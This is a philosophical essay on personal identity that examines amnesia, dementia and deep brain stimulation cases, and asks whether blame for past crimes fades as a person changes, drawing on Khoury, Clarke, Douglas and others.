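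If a person's mental state includes stored memories and beliefs, the patient survives, because the connections that hold her memories outlast the brain activity. It is less clear whether she believes anything while her brain is cold and silent. A sleeping woman would say that theft is wrong if someone woke her and asked. Surgeons would have to restart the patient's circulation and warm her before she could answer. The only difference seems to be how long an answer takes, so the patient would still have her beliefs, just as salt in a sealed jar is still soluble. Anyone who disagrees must accept that stored mental states also have gaps, and that only something physical persists while the patient's brain is silent.

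The silent brain counts against the occurrent reading of the momentary view, but none of this affects the metaphysical arguments that everything is momentary. If those arguments are right, the patient was a series of very brief things before the operation and remained one during it.

### The embodied mind view

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that each of us is essentially a mind embodied in a particular brain. In *Withering Minds*, Lyreskog (2021) explains that on this view a person lasts as long as there is enough "physical and functional continuity of the brain" to preserve the capacity for consciousness, even if they lose all their memories and traits. The patient on the operating table survives because her brain keeps this capacity, even while she can't use it.

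The main argument for McMahan's view is that it avoids two implausible results. If survival required psychological continuity, someone who lost their memories and character to a disease would be gone while still awake and talking, and McMahan thinks most people don't believe this. Lyreskog replies that the evidence about what people believe is mixed. If survival required only a living brain, a person would still exist when their brain could only keep their lungs working and they would never be conscious again. On McMahan's view, a person stops existing when nobody is left who could feel anything. The view also gives the man in Williams's story, who will lose his memories and then be tortured, a reason to fear the torture, since the brain that feels the pain will be his.

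Lyreskog's hardest case for the view is an imaginary man called Fenix, whose disease destroys nearly everything his brain has stored, though he never entirely loses consciousness. Doctors then regrow the tissue over three years. At 68 he has the abilities of a healthy man of his age, but none of his old memories, values or attachments. On McMahan's view he is still the same man. But McMahan also thinks that how much reason people have to care about their own future depends partly on how much of their psychology will continue, so Fenix had little reason beforehand to care that he would survive. Lyreskog finds this hard to accept and concludes that the man who emerges from the treatment is someone else.

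The combination is less strange than it sounds, because Parfit had already argued that identity can be separated from what matters in survival, and a friend might reasonably say that Fenix is alive but has lost almost everything. McMahan's view also may not imply that he survives. Neurons normally last a lifetime, and if nearly all of Fenix's are new, it is debatable whether his brain has been physically continuous in the way the view requires.

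Lyreskog responds by requiring that a person also keep their deeper values, personality and relationships. But keeping one's values, like resemblance, isn't transitive, so on the revised view the woman in the cell might not be the robber, even though she has only grown older. Lyreskog allows that it can be "more correct" to deny that two people are the same than to affirm it, but numerical identity doesn't come in degrees.

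### The animal in the cell

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks we should look beyond the brain to the whole organism. He defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal. Physical processes such as breathing and metabolism keep an animal in existence, and most animalists think we need no psychological link to continue existing.

Olson's main argument starts from the human animal sitting on the bunk in the cell. It has a healthy brain and behaves as thinking things do, so presumably it thinks. If the woman is instead something that lasts only as long as her psychology continues, then two beings on the bunk have each of her thoughts. The animal is also rational and self-aware, so by Locke's definition it is a second person. And the woman can't tell which of the two she is, because any reasoning that persuaded her she was not the animal would persuade the animal of the same thing.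 The simplest way to avoid these problems is to say that she is the animal.

Some opponents, including Shoemaker, deny that human animals think. They have to explain why a living thing with a working human brain would lack thoughts, and Shoemaker's explanation is highly controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Noonan replies that "I" refers only to persons, and that a person must by definition persist through psychological continuity. When the animal thinks "I am a person", it is thinking about the woman, so the thought is true. This explains how she can know what she is, but it still leaves two thinkers on the bunk. Worm theorists will mind this less than others, since they already believe that many overlapping things share each of her thoughts.

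The strongest objection to animalism involves transplants. Suppose surgeons moved the brain of the woman from the cell into another woman's empty skull. The person who woke up would remember the first woman's life and ask for her friends. But moving a brain doesn't seem to move the animal, any more than moving a liver does. So the animalist has to say that the second woman received a new brain and the first was left with an empty head. Most people find this very hard to believe.

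Animalists answer with a second case. A man has a tumour that will kill him unless he receives a healthy donated brain, which will bring the donor's memories and preferences with it. It isn't obvious that he would fail to survive the operation, though he would suffer the terrible loss of his own memories and preferences, so it isn't obvious that the person who wakes up is the donor either. This is a fair point, but it only weakens the intuition that a person goes with their brain. The case for animalism still depends on whether the argument about two thinkers outweighs what is left of that intuition.

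Supporters of "new animalism" avoid the conflict by denying that the animal stays behind. They say that surgeons who remove a living brain cut the animal down to the size of a brain and then give it new parts. This matches McMahan's view of transplants, but the two views can still differ about the beginning and end of life. Most animalists say that the woman was once a foetus of 12 weeks and could survive in a permanent vegetative state, while on McMahan's view she begins and ends with her brain's capacity for consciousness.

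Stopping the circulation raises a question for animalists too, because a patient with no heartbeat or blood flow does little of what living animals do. They can reply that she is still able to resume her life, just as McMahan can say that she is still able to regain consciousness.

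## Patients who have lost memory or changed in character

Patients whose brains go electrically silent during surgery usually wake with their memories. Some people with brain damage stay awake but forget nearly everything that happens to them, and others remember their lives but change in character. If a real person could be reduced to a present mental state, it would probably be one of the patients with brain damage.

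### Waking up every few minutes

In 1985, a viral brain infection destroyed the hippocampus of Clive Wearing, a British musician, and from then on he forgot most things within a minute. He filled his diary with the words "I am now awake", often crossing out earlier entries because he didn't believe them. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three more people with this feeling of having just woken, whose immune systems had attacked the same part of the brain. One felt as if he had woken from a three-minute nap, and another felt that she was "re-existing".

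Galen Strawson's "comings-to" resemble Clive Wearing's experience, but Strawson knows that he was awake a minute earlier. Wearing believed that he had been unconscious, although his family had just watched him talking. People can therefore wrongly feel that they have only just come into being, so the feeling is poor evidence of how long a person lasts. A defender of the momentary view could reply that Wearing really was new each minute. But that view implies the same of everyone, and most people don't have the feeling.

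Servais and colleagues named the condition after William James's stream of consciousness, but the name may be too strong. Their patients answered questions in whole sentences, so their experience evidently continued from one second to the next, which is all that Barry Dainton's theory of overlapping specious presents requires. They had no memory of the minutes before. But forgetting can't fully explain the condition, because many people with severe amnesia never report such awakenings.

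Wearing's knowledge of facts was largely unaffected, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*. He could still play the piano and conduct, and he greeted his wife with delight whenever she came back into the room. He still had this knowledge, these skills and his love for his wife while he was eating lunch, even though none of them was then part of his occurrent state.

### A man without a single remembered day

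A Canadian known to researchers as K.C. suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. Afterwards he could not recall any experience from his life or imagine one in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know, and described his state of mind as "blank".

But K.C. still knew a lot about himself. He knew that he had finished high school, that he had visited New Orleans and that his brother was dead. In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report that he put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and that he did not know about four of the other five. He also understood that the past is fixed. When they asked whether a murderer could later undo the crime, he said no.

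He had been a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands, but after the accident he became calm, quiet and content. When asked to describe himself, he described his new character. He had somehow learned what he was now like without remembering anything he had done since the accident.

Memory loss alone probably didn't cause this change, since the accident had injured other parts of his brain too. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, describe another amnesic man, D.A., who remained warm and gregarious and used humour to cover his lapses. They also asked K.C.'s mother about his friendships. He had five close relationships, compared with an average of 9.7 (range 2 to 22) among healthy older men. He was about as close to these people as the other men were to theirs, but most were family, and he had made no new close friend in three decades.

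K.C.'s case is a serious problem for theories that base personal identity only on memories of experiences. Thomas Reid's general doesn't remember his childhood, but he remembers being an officer, who in turn remembered being a boy. K.C. had no such chain of memories, because he couldn't remember the previous day. These theories imply that the young man died in the accident and that no person has existed in his body for more than a few minutes at a time since. His parents and siblings evidently thought he had survived.

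Parfit's psychological continuity doesn't depend on memories alone, so K.C. is more likely to have survived on that view. The accident destroyed his memories of experiences and much of his character, but left his language, his knowledge and his attachments. Parfit's criterion requires that at least half of a person's mental links remain. Whether K.C.'s did depends on how much each link counts, which nobody can measure. On the brain-based and animal views, he clearly survived.

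### Waiting for a larger reward

People who live entirely in the present should have little reason to wait for money. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, a doctoral dissertation (Kwan, 2015), describes an experiment in which six amnesic patients, including K.C., chose repeatedly between a smaller sum now and $100 or $2,000 after a delay of one week to ten years. After each choice, a computer adjusted the smaller sum until the patient valued it as much as the delayed reward. Twenty healthy people did the same task.

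Everyone valued the money less the longer they had to wait for it, and the patients did so at normal rates. K.C. was at the 50th percentile of patience for $100 and the 63rd for $2,000. The other patients ranged from about the 25th percentile to the 81st. The rewards were imaginary, but Kwan cites several experiments in which people chose much the same way with real money. When Kwan asked K.C. what he would do with the money, he supposed he would "put it in the bank".

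Six patients are too few to reveal a small difference, and there is some evidence that amnesia matters when a choice depends on picturing the future. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a later experiment in which healthy people became more willing to wait for a reward when they imagined how they would spend it, but amnesic patients did not. Kwan had earlier found, however, that most of the amnesic patients became more willing to wait when reminded of their own future plans. In *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, researchers offered people with Alzheimer's disease concrete rewards, such as food, as well as money. The disease made them more impulsive specifically when they had to imagine the later reward.

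The most likely explanation is that K.C. cared about his future much as many people care about their pensions. He knew that he would be there and that more money would be better, though he couldn't picture himself spending it. This is strong evidence against the idea that amnesia reduces a person to their present mental state. It isn't evidence that K.C. was one lasting person, since someone who existed only for a moment might also want a successor to have more money.

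### What relatives say

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", though he remembered his past. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which kinds of mental damage lead people to say this. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, from online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and self-restraint, Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement.

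Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of a long list of traits had changed. The researchers compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity, humour and energy. They also asked four questions about identity and one about daily life.

| Average answer | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
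|---|---|---|---|
| Still know who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Changes are deep, not superficial (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The diseases disrupted daily life about equally, but relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in who the patient was. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. A patient whose moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more than another's scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and indistinguishable from zero for memory loss and non-moral traits.

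The result for memory is less secure than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half that of moral change. It wasn't statistically significant, but with 114 patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The same relatives rated the patient's morals and identity. A wife who feels she is living with a stranger may therefore judge her husband less loyal and kind. Strohminger and Nichols tested a version of this explanation, in which a worsening relationship changes how relatives see the patient's identity, and it fitted the data less well than their own. But they questioned everyone only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

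The researchers asked relatives partly because patients have trouble judging how much they have changed. They need memory to compare themselves with who they used to be, and many people with dementia don't know that they are ill. In a survey of 1,246 caregivers by Kane, Dodge and colleagues (2023), *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)*, only 36% said that the patient was aware or mostly aware of the symptoms. So the patients who seem most changed to others may often feel no change.

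### "That is no longer my father"

Lyreskog contrasts two things that the child of someone with dementia might say. "My father is no longer the same person" is about likeness, while "That is no longer my father", taken literally, denies numerical identity. Strohminger and Nichols's questions can't separate the two, because a wife may say that her husband often seems like a stranger and still have no doubt that he is the man she married. On one question, relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia rated the changes at 80.6 out of 100 on average, where 100 meant that the changes "fundamentally change who the person is". But people also say that about a drastic change of character without denying numerical identity, and the average answers to the other three questions were near the middle of the scale. *The moral self and moral duties* acknowledges that its experiments with imagined patients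 could not fully separate likeness from identity either.

The literal claim has defenders. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that someone with severe dementia may no longer be psychologically continuous with the person who fell ill, and she used this to question whether the patient's earlier treatment decisions should still be binding. Boniolo (2021), in *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity*, objects that she doesn't say when the break in continuity occurs. He also cites the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argued that there is often no break in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's.

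Some people with severe dementia have lucid episodes in which they can talk as they used to. Boniolo thinks that a psychological theory would have to treat such a patient as the old person when lucid and as someone else the rest of the time, which he finds bizarre. But the theory doesn't have to say this. If a woman recognises her daughter today after a month of not doing so, something in her brain must have preserved the knowledge, so she had a stored state that she couldn't use. Lucid episodes are a problem only for theories based on what a patient can bring to mind at the time.

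Boniolo himself holds that a person's identity consists in the continuity of the whole body's characteristics, including its metabolism, immune system, behaviour and brain. He argues that nobody thinks severe heart disease turns a patient into someone else, and that there is no reason to treat brain disease differently. A psychological theorist will reply that brain disease is different because a person can receive a new heart and keep every belief they had. The comparison persuades only people who already doubt that the mind has a special role in identity.

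Lyreskog discusses a fourth approach, on which a person's identity is the story they tell about their own life. This fits what families grieve for when a parent can no longer tell that story. But as he points out, it is a poor account of survival, because a story can be *self*-told only if the teller is the person it is about. A person doesn't cease to exist by muddling the story.

### When doctors can turn the change off

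Dementia develops over years and is irreversible, whereas deep brain stimulation can change people within seconds. Surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to structures deep in the brain, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Some patients have become apathetic or hypersexual after the operation, as Tesink (2025) notes in *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders*. *Becoming more oneself?* summarises a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after it. The patients had become more impulsive and less persistent. Their relatives also thought they were less likely to consider consequences before acting, but the patients noticed no change in this.

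Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, found a much more favourable pattern. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Six months after surgery, 27 of 49 patients rated themselves as noticeably changed on at least one of these. Of the 43 changes, 38 were gains, and only four patients (8%) reported losing some of a characteristic they valued. Ratings by partners and other carers were very similar.

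Merner and colleagues criticise the early reports for relying on small, unrepresentative groups and on people's recollections of what patients were like before. The criticism is fair, but their method would also miss some of the changes that worried earlier researchers. For example, a man could keep the humour, kindness and faith he feared losing but start gambling. They also had no comparison group of patients who did not have surgery, and Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found a lack of randomised trials across the field. The true rate of unwanted change is uncertain and depends on what one counts as personality.

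Some changes disappear when a brain stimulator is turned off. In 1999 doctors in Paris described a 65-year-old woman who became suicidally sad within seconds after they turned on one electrode and recovered within 90 seconds after they turned it off. It would be strange to say that another woman took her place for a few minutes. But doctors publish cases like hers because they are dramatic, so these cases don't show how often changes reverse. Some changes probably don't, because disease progression and changes in medication can also alter a patient's character.

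Patients describe the effects of deep brain stimulation in opposite ways. According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gilbert and colleagues found that some felt estranged from themselves and powerless, while others felt that treatment had restored who they were before the illness. In interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers, summarised in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, some also described their earlier self returning. If Parkinson's had replaced these patients with different people, the originals would have ceased to exist for years and then come back. It is much simpler to say that the same people existed throughout and that the illness changed their character.

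In 2004, a Dutch patient's doctors reported that brain stimulation had made him manic and reckless with money, but that without it he was calm and bedridden. They turned the stimulation down and asked him to choose. He chose to have it turned up again, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital, and he evidently expected to be the same person afterwards. Parfit's criterion supports this expectation, because the manic man had the same brain and kept most of his memories, knowledge and attachments.

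## Arguments about blame for what an earlier self did

Relatives who say that a patient has become a different person rarely doubt who the patient is, and on most theories of identity the woman in the cell is the robber. Philosophers disagree about whether she is as much to blame for the robbery now as she was on the day. Several think that blame can fade while the person goes on existing. Others think that it lasts as long as the person does, or longer. A few think that someone can be to blame for a deed that, strictly speaking, another person did.

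### Blame on the day and blame forty years later

Andrew Khoury's *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012) distinguishes how much someone is to blame for an act when she does it (synchronic blameworthiness) from how much she is to blame for it at some later time (diachronic blameworthiness).

The first question is how blameworthy the robber was at the time, which depends only on what was true during the robbery. She knew that she was taking other people's money, and she could have walked out of the shop. Suppose this made her blameworthy to degree 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. Nothing she did afterwards can change that figure. The second question is how blameworthy the woman of 60 is for the robbery.

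Khoury gives the example of Jane, who cruelly insults her brother. In one version of the story, she is ashamed, works on her character and apologises a year later, by which time she couldn't seriously consider hurting him. In the other, she doesn't change and isn't sorry. Jane is equally to blame in both versions when she makes the insult, but Khoury thinks that a year later she is less to blame in the first.

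Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that a person's blameworthiness can diminish, an idea people may resist because they feel that the past can't be undone. They accept the trivial claim that if a woman was blameworthy to degree 7 for a robbery at 20, it will always be true that she was blameworthy to that degree at 20, but they reject the substantive claim that she remains so at every later age. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as a woman who was a fast swimmer at 20 may be slow at 60, though it will always be true that she was fast at 20.

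### Why being the same person might not be enough

There is some reason to think that blame for a past act doesn't diminish. Khoury and Matheson describe identical twins, Barry and Larry. Barry robs a liquor store and kills the owner, but a court convicts Larry. Barry is to blame and Larry isn't, and the obvious explanation is that Barry is the person who did it. If identity explains who is to blame, and identity has no degrees, it is natural to think that blame doesn't diminish either.

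Their argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that anyone who is the same person as a wrongdoer is exactly as blameworthy as the wrongdoer was at the time.
2. On animal views, a person lasts as long as her body's vital functions continue, whatever happens to her mind.
3. On psychological views, she lasts as long as there is an overlapping chain of mental links, and such a chain can join two times that have no distinctive belief, desire or memory in common.
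4. So on either view, someone could be the wrongdoer and share none of the wrongdoer's distinctive traits.
5. She would still be fully blameworthy, so her blame would have nothing to do with what she is now like.
6. But blame attributes a flaw to the person we blame, so whether she deserves it must depend on what she is like.
7. So being the same person is not enough.

"Distinctive" traits are those that vary from person to person, so believing that two and two make four does not count. A better psychological theory could not easily avoid the third step, because it would still have to rely on chains of psychological connections, and a chain can continue after everything it started with has been replaced. McMahan's view gives the same result, since a brain can keep its capacity for consciousness through any change of character.

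The main example is Leon, who at 30 is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the people of an island. Water from the island's well lets him live for centuries, and his character changes gradually, as everyone's does. At 530 he has the mind of a moral saint and no memory of the massacre. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer to blame for it.

Reaching Leon's condition may not take so many centuries. If people lost 1% of their mental links each month, someone who began with 10,000 would have one left after about 76 years. On that assumption, the woman in the cell, with about 80 links left, is already close to Leon's condition. But most people probably keep a few links for life, so real offenders are unlikely to reach that condition.

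The shopkeeper might visit the cell and be furious. If the woman were like Leon, Khoury and Matheson would call this anger reasonable but mistaken, like that of a friend with overwhelming but misleading evidence that you spread a rumour about her. They allow that someone like Leon may still owe compensation, because people can owe it just for benefiting from a wrong. It would be hard to explain to the shopkeeper that she may be owed her money back but is wrong to resent the woman who took it.

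On the positive view Khoury and Matheson sketch, blame fades as the relevant links between the wrongdoer and the later person disappear. They don't say how quickly it fades or which links are relevant. Khoury thinks the relevant links are the attitudes that produced the act. If Jack was rude to Jill because he was a narcissist, he remains to blame as long as he is one, even if he has lost his old passion for politics. The robber acted from recklessness and a belief that property was a swindle, and the woman in the cell has neither. On Khoury's view she would bear little or no blame, even if she had kept all her memories, her friends and her sense of humour. If every mental link counted equally, losing only those two attitudes would hardly reduce her blame.

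### The case for permanent blame

Clarke (2022) argues in *Still Guilty* that anyone who is once worthy of blame for something always is. He reasons that someone guilty of a moral offence remains guilty of it, just as a convict who has served her sentence is still guilty of the crime. On his account, being guilty means being culpable, which means being to blame, which means being worthy of blame.

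He uses "blame" to mean an attitude, such as resentment, in which we hold an act against someone. We can have this attitude silently, and towards people who are long dead. He doesn't claim that a guilty person always deserves punishment, or that anyone should go on blaming her. The woman in the cell could remain blameworthy forever even if the people around her had good reasons to stop blaming her.

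Clarke agrees that blame attributes a flaw, but replies that Leon has one, since he committed mass murder. To avoid this reply, Khoury and Matheson need the more specific claim that blame attributes to someone the bad attitudes behind the act, as attitudes he *still* has. Clarke thinks that blaming the dead is a counterexample. If death is annihilation, Hitler has no attitudes now. People who blame him know this, and their blame is not a mistake. Khoury and Matheson say it will always be true that Hitler was blameworthy in 1945. Clarke answers that this is only a judgement about the past, whereas condemning Hitler today is a fitting present attitude.

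He also objects to talking as though Leon at 30 and Leon at 530 could be blameworthy separately. If people are worms, these are two stages of one person, and only the person can be blameworthy. This is fair, but as Clarke accepts, we can still ask whether blaming that person becomes less fitting as time passes.

The example of the dead seems to defeat the claim that blame always attributes present bad attitudes, but the last step of Clarke's own argument is less secure. Andreas Carlsson, a philosopher Clarke discusses, accepts that someone who did wrong without excuse will always have done so, but denies that this settles whether resentment is still appropriate. Because Clarke insists that blame is more than noticing a mark on someone's record, he needs to explain why a permanent mark makes resentment permanently fitting. Most of his article answers objections instead.

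Clarke does offer a reason why resentment should fade even if blameworthiness doesn't. A neighbour screams at a ten-year-old girl, Megan, because her ball has rolled into his flowerbed, and he never apologises. It would be unreasonable for her to be as angry at 40 as she was that day. Clarke compares this with grief. The loss of a loved one may be just as great ten years later, but someone who has grieved for those ten years has reason to grieve less. This explanation works for Megan, who has had thirty years to be angry, but less well for a police officer who first hears of the robbery today and is inclined to be lenient with a churchgoing woman of 60. He hasn't spent any time resenting her, so something about the woman herself seems to explain his leniency.

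### Whether suffering uses up blame

Carlsson thinks that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. Guilt is painful, and a wrongdoer who has felt enough of it deserves no more, so she is no longer blameworthy. Clarke objects that the dead can't feel anything, so on this view nobody could be blameworthy after death. He also points out that praise works differently, since Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, is no less praiseworthy for having enjoyed some praise in her lifetime.

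Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, tries to explain how blameworthiness can end without implying that the dead are no longer to blame. On his account, people are blameworthy when they deserve harm for what they did, and they become less so as they receive it, particularly when others blame them as a form of retribution. Harm includes any setback to someone's interests, even one they never feel. Fazeli argues that a person's interests outlast their death, so a wrongdoer who died unpunished is still to blame, and harm done to him after his death can reduce that blame. He thinks this holds whether or not responsibility requires personal identity.

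On this account, the woman in the cell is still wholly to blame for the robbery if nobody has ever punished her for it, however much she has changed. But the account also implies that a robber who served a long sentence and came out boasting of the robbery would no longer be to blame for it, which seems wrong. Fazeli could say that the boasting is a new wrong, but most people would probably still blame the robber for the original crime too. The claim that events can harm someone who no longer exists is also controversial.

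### Blame without identity, and desert without a further fact

The example of the twins suggests that nobody can be to blame for another person's act. David Shoemaker challenged this in a 2012 article, "Responsibility Without Identity". (He is not Sydney Shoemaker, who helped develop the idea of quasi-memory.) According to Fazeli, David Shoemaker considered people who can no longer identify with what they once did, and questioned whether identity is what makes a past action someone's own.

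Khoury also uses the case of division to argue that blame can pass to someone who is not the wrongdoer. Suppose the patient whose two brain halves go into two bodies had robbed a shop the week before. Lefty and Righty both wake up remembering the robbery and sharing the attitudes behind it. On most psychological theories neither of them is the patient, but it would be very odd if both were innocent. The philosopher David Wiggins remarked that a criminal could "scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission".

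A worm theorist who agrees with David Lewis can say that Lefty and Righty were both in the shop, and someone who believes in souls can say that one of them may have been. The case is persuasive for anyone else, though it raises the question whether each should serve the whole sentence. In *Time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015), Sebo makes the broader claim that we already hold people responsible in ordinary practice for actions they did not perform.

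If blame doesn't require identity, some other condition must keep innocent people from being blamed. Khoury counts two mental states as linked only if they are both similar and causally related. This clears Larry, who may be as greedy as Barry but whose greed didn't come from Barry's. It may not clear a son whose mother, a robber, taught him that property is a swindle, since his belief resembles hers and she caused it. To exclude him, the link must have the right sort of cause, a qualification that Siderits left unexplained in the Buddhist account of responsibility. Requiring that one brain, or part of it, has preserved the attitude would exclude the son and still include Lefty and Righty. In *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, Khoury considers whether attitudes could make an individual responsible for what a group once did, but worries that this would make blame depend too much on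 luck.

Parfit had asked whether desert is possible if reductionism is true. If only physical and mental links join the woman to the robber, one might conclude that she no more deserves punishment for the robbery than a stranger does. On this extreme view, only a further fact, such as having the same soul, could make someone deserve punishment for an earlier act. A more moderate view holds that psychological links are enough. Parfit thought that a reductionist could defend either view and that neither had been refuted.

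But it is hard to see why a further fact, such as having the same soul, would make someone deserve blame for what an earlier self did. Locke imagined a man whose soul had once belonged to Nestor, a Greek at the siege of Troy, but who was conscious of nothing Nestor did. Sharing a soul doesn't seem to make this man answerable for Nestor's actions. If having the same soul isn't enough to make someone deserve blame, the absence of souls is a poor reason to think that no one deserves it.

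Parfit was closer to the moderate view. He suggested that a convict who is now less psychologically connected to himself at the time of the crime may deserve less punishment, and that he may deserve none if the connections are very weak.

### Forgetting, escaping and growing old

Suppose that the woman in the cell had forgotten the robbery but still thought property was a swindle and was willing to rob another shop. On Locke's theory, she would be innocent if she could never recover the memory. On Khoury's view, she would be about as blameworthy as before, because her memory of the robbery played no part in causing it. Khoury's answer seems better, since forgetting the robbery has not made her less willing to commit another.

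The reverse case is harder for Khoury. In the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, Red, a prisoner who committed a murder as a teenager, tells a parole board forty years later that he regrets it every day. "That kid's long gone," he says, "this old man is all that's left". Khoury presents him as so detached from the motives behind his crime that more punishment can seem pointless and cruel. But Red also says that he has to live with what he did. If he is no longer to blame, his guilt is misplaced. Khoury and Matheson similarly say that any guilt Leon felt might be admirable but would be irrational. Yet a reformed murderer who felt only the regret any decent stranger would feel seems to have missed something.

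An offender might also try to change in order to escape blame. Khoury (2022), in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, replies that this is very hard, because someone's values are tied to so many of her other beliefs, feelings and habits that she can't get rid of them overnight or by doing a little charity work. Clarke, however, imagines a serial rapist who takes a pill, knowing that it will turn him into a serial murderer who always respects sexual consent. On Khoury's view, he would seem to escape responsibility for the rapes.

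Khoury could say that contempt for other people lay behind the rapes and that the murderer still has it. That answer doesn't work if the pill turns the rapist into a saint. The saint might be to blame for having taken the pill, but not if it also removed the motive for taking it. Khoury would then have to accept that the crimes no longer count against the saint. This would be a strange escape, because little that the rapist cared about would survive. But his freedom would, and his victims would have reason to complain.

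The third offender never repents and simply gets old. Khoury and Matheson mention an old man living quietly in Canada who turns out to have been a Nazi guard. They think we feel torn about him partly because we don't know how much he has changed. But suppose we knew that he had lost interest in politics, that his hatreds had faded, and that he hardly ever thought about the people he had guarded. On Khoury's view, repentance is only one way of losing the attitudes behind a crime, so this man would be no more to blame than if he had repented. Many people would disagree. Even if they accepted that his hatreds were gone, they might object that he had a lifetime to do something about his crimes and did nothing.

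### Punishing someone for failing to make amends

Douglas (2019), in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, develops this complaint into an argument. An 80-year-old committed a serious wrong at 20, has done nothing about it since, and is only weakly connected to the young man he was. If blame fades as connectedness weakens, and if nobody should be punished more than their blame warrants, then a court should reduce his punishment or drop it. People who think punishment is about desert accept the second condition, and most of those who want punishment to deter crime or reform offenders also accept some such limit.

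Parfit had supported this kind of leniency with the example of a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Douglas notes an objection by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, that the man's good works may have partly made up for the injury, which would explain our leniency without appealing to connectedness. Douglas suggests a different test, starting from the case of Oskar Gröning, an Auschwitz administrator who received a four-year sentence in 2015 as an accessory to at least 300,000 murders. He asks us to imagine instead an enthusiastic killer who is equally old, healthy and unrepentant. Even if this man has few links to his younger self, it isn't obvious that he should get a lighter sentence.

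Douglas's solution is that a serious wrong creates a duty to put it right, for example by apologising, paying compensation or giving oneself up. Ignoring this duty is a second wrong, which creates its own duty, and so on. For illustration, he supposes that each duty lasts twenty years, until the links to the earlier self are too weak to sustain it. The next table applies this to the robbery and assumes, for simplicity, that each failure is half as serious as the wrong that was not put right.

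| Age | Wrong | Seriousness (robbery = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The robbery | 100 |
| 20 to 40 | Doing nothing to put the robbery right | 50 |
| 40 to 60 | Doing nothing to put that failure right | 25 |
| 60 to 80 | Doing nothing to put the second failure right | 12.5 |

On these figures, the woman of 60 would be responsible for a wrong a quarter as serious as the robbery, even if she were no longer to blame for the robbery itself. Douglas gives no such numbers. He thinks failing to repair a wrong is usually less serious than committing it, just as stealing a phone is worse than not returning it the next day. But a failure that continues for years may add up to a wrong as bad as the original.

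Courts don't normally treat a failure to make amends as a separate crime, and Douglas admits that his account may seem to punish people for the wrong thing. He answers that the robbery and the later failures can be parts of one long wrong, violating someone's rights without making amends.

Forgetting causes more trouble for Douglas's account. The woman in the cell knew at 25 that she had robbed a shop and did nothing to put it right. If she had forgotten the robbery by 40, she could hardly have known that there was anything to put right, and people are usually to blame only for failures they could have recognised. The series of wrongs would then end, and twenty years later she would no longer be answerable for any of them. The account is therefore best suited to offenders who remember what they did.

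### Changing an offender's brain during the sentence

A medical treatment might weaken mental links faster than time does. Some countries already give sex offenders drugs that suppress testosterone, and researchers have reported that weak electric currents through the scalp reduced aggression in offenders. Tesink imagines a violent offender who receives a ten-year sentence, accepts a similar brain treatment and then has to serve the rest. If the treatment removes the dispositions behind his crimes, she argues, he is less to blame than he was when he was sentenced. The remaining years may then be more than he deserves.

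It isn't clear how much the sentence should fall. Suppose that he has the treatment two years into a ten-year sentence and it halves his blame. Tesink says that he then deserves less punishment in total, which suggests a limit of five years, with three still to serve. One could also say that the first two years were right for the man he was then, and halve only the remaining eight, which leaves four more to serve.

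She considers the objection that blame is fixed at the time of the crime. She replies that, even so, more and more of the punishment would fall on someone only weakly connected to the offender who earned it. But people who make this objection usually think that desert depends on identity, and the treated prisoner is the same man. Her reply will persuade only those who already think that desert depends on connectedness.

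Tesink argues that parole doesn't solve the problem, because parole boards ask whether a prisoner is dangerous, not how much he is still to blame. Giving the treatment only after the sentence would avoid the problem, but it would delay treatment that might help the prisoner and make the prison less violent. She accepts that brain treatments don't typically change people drastically, but thinks even a small change could matter a great deal because the treatment would target the traits behind the crime.

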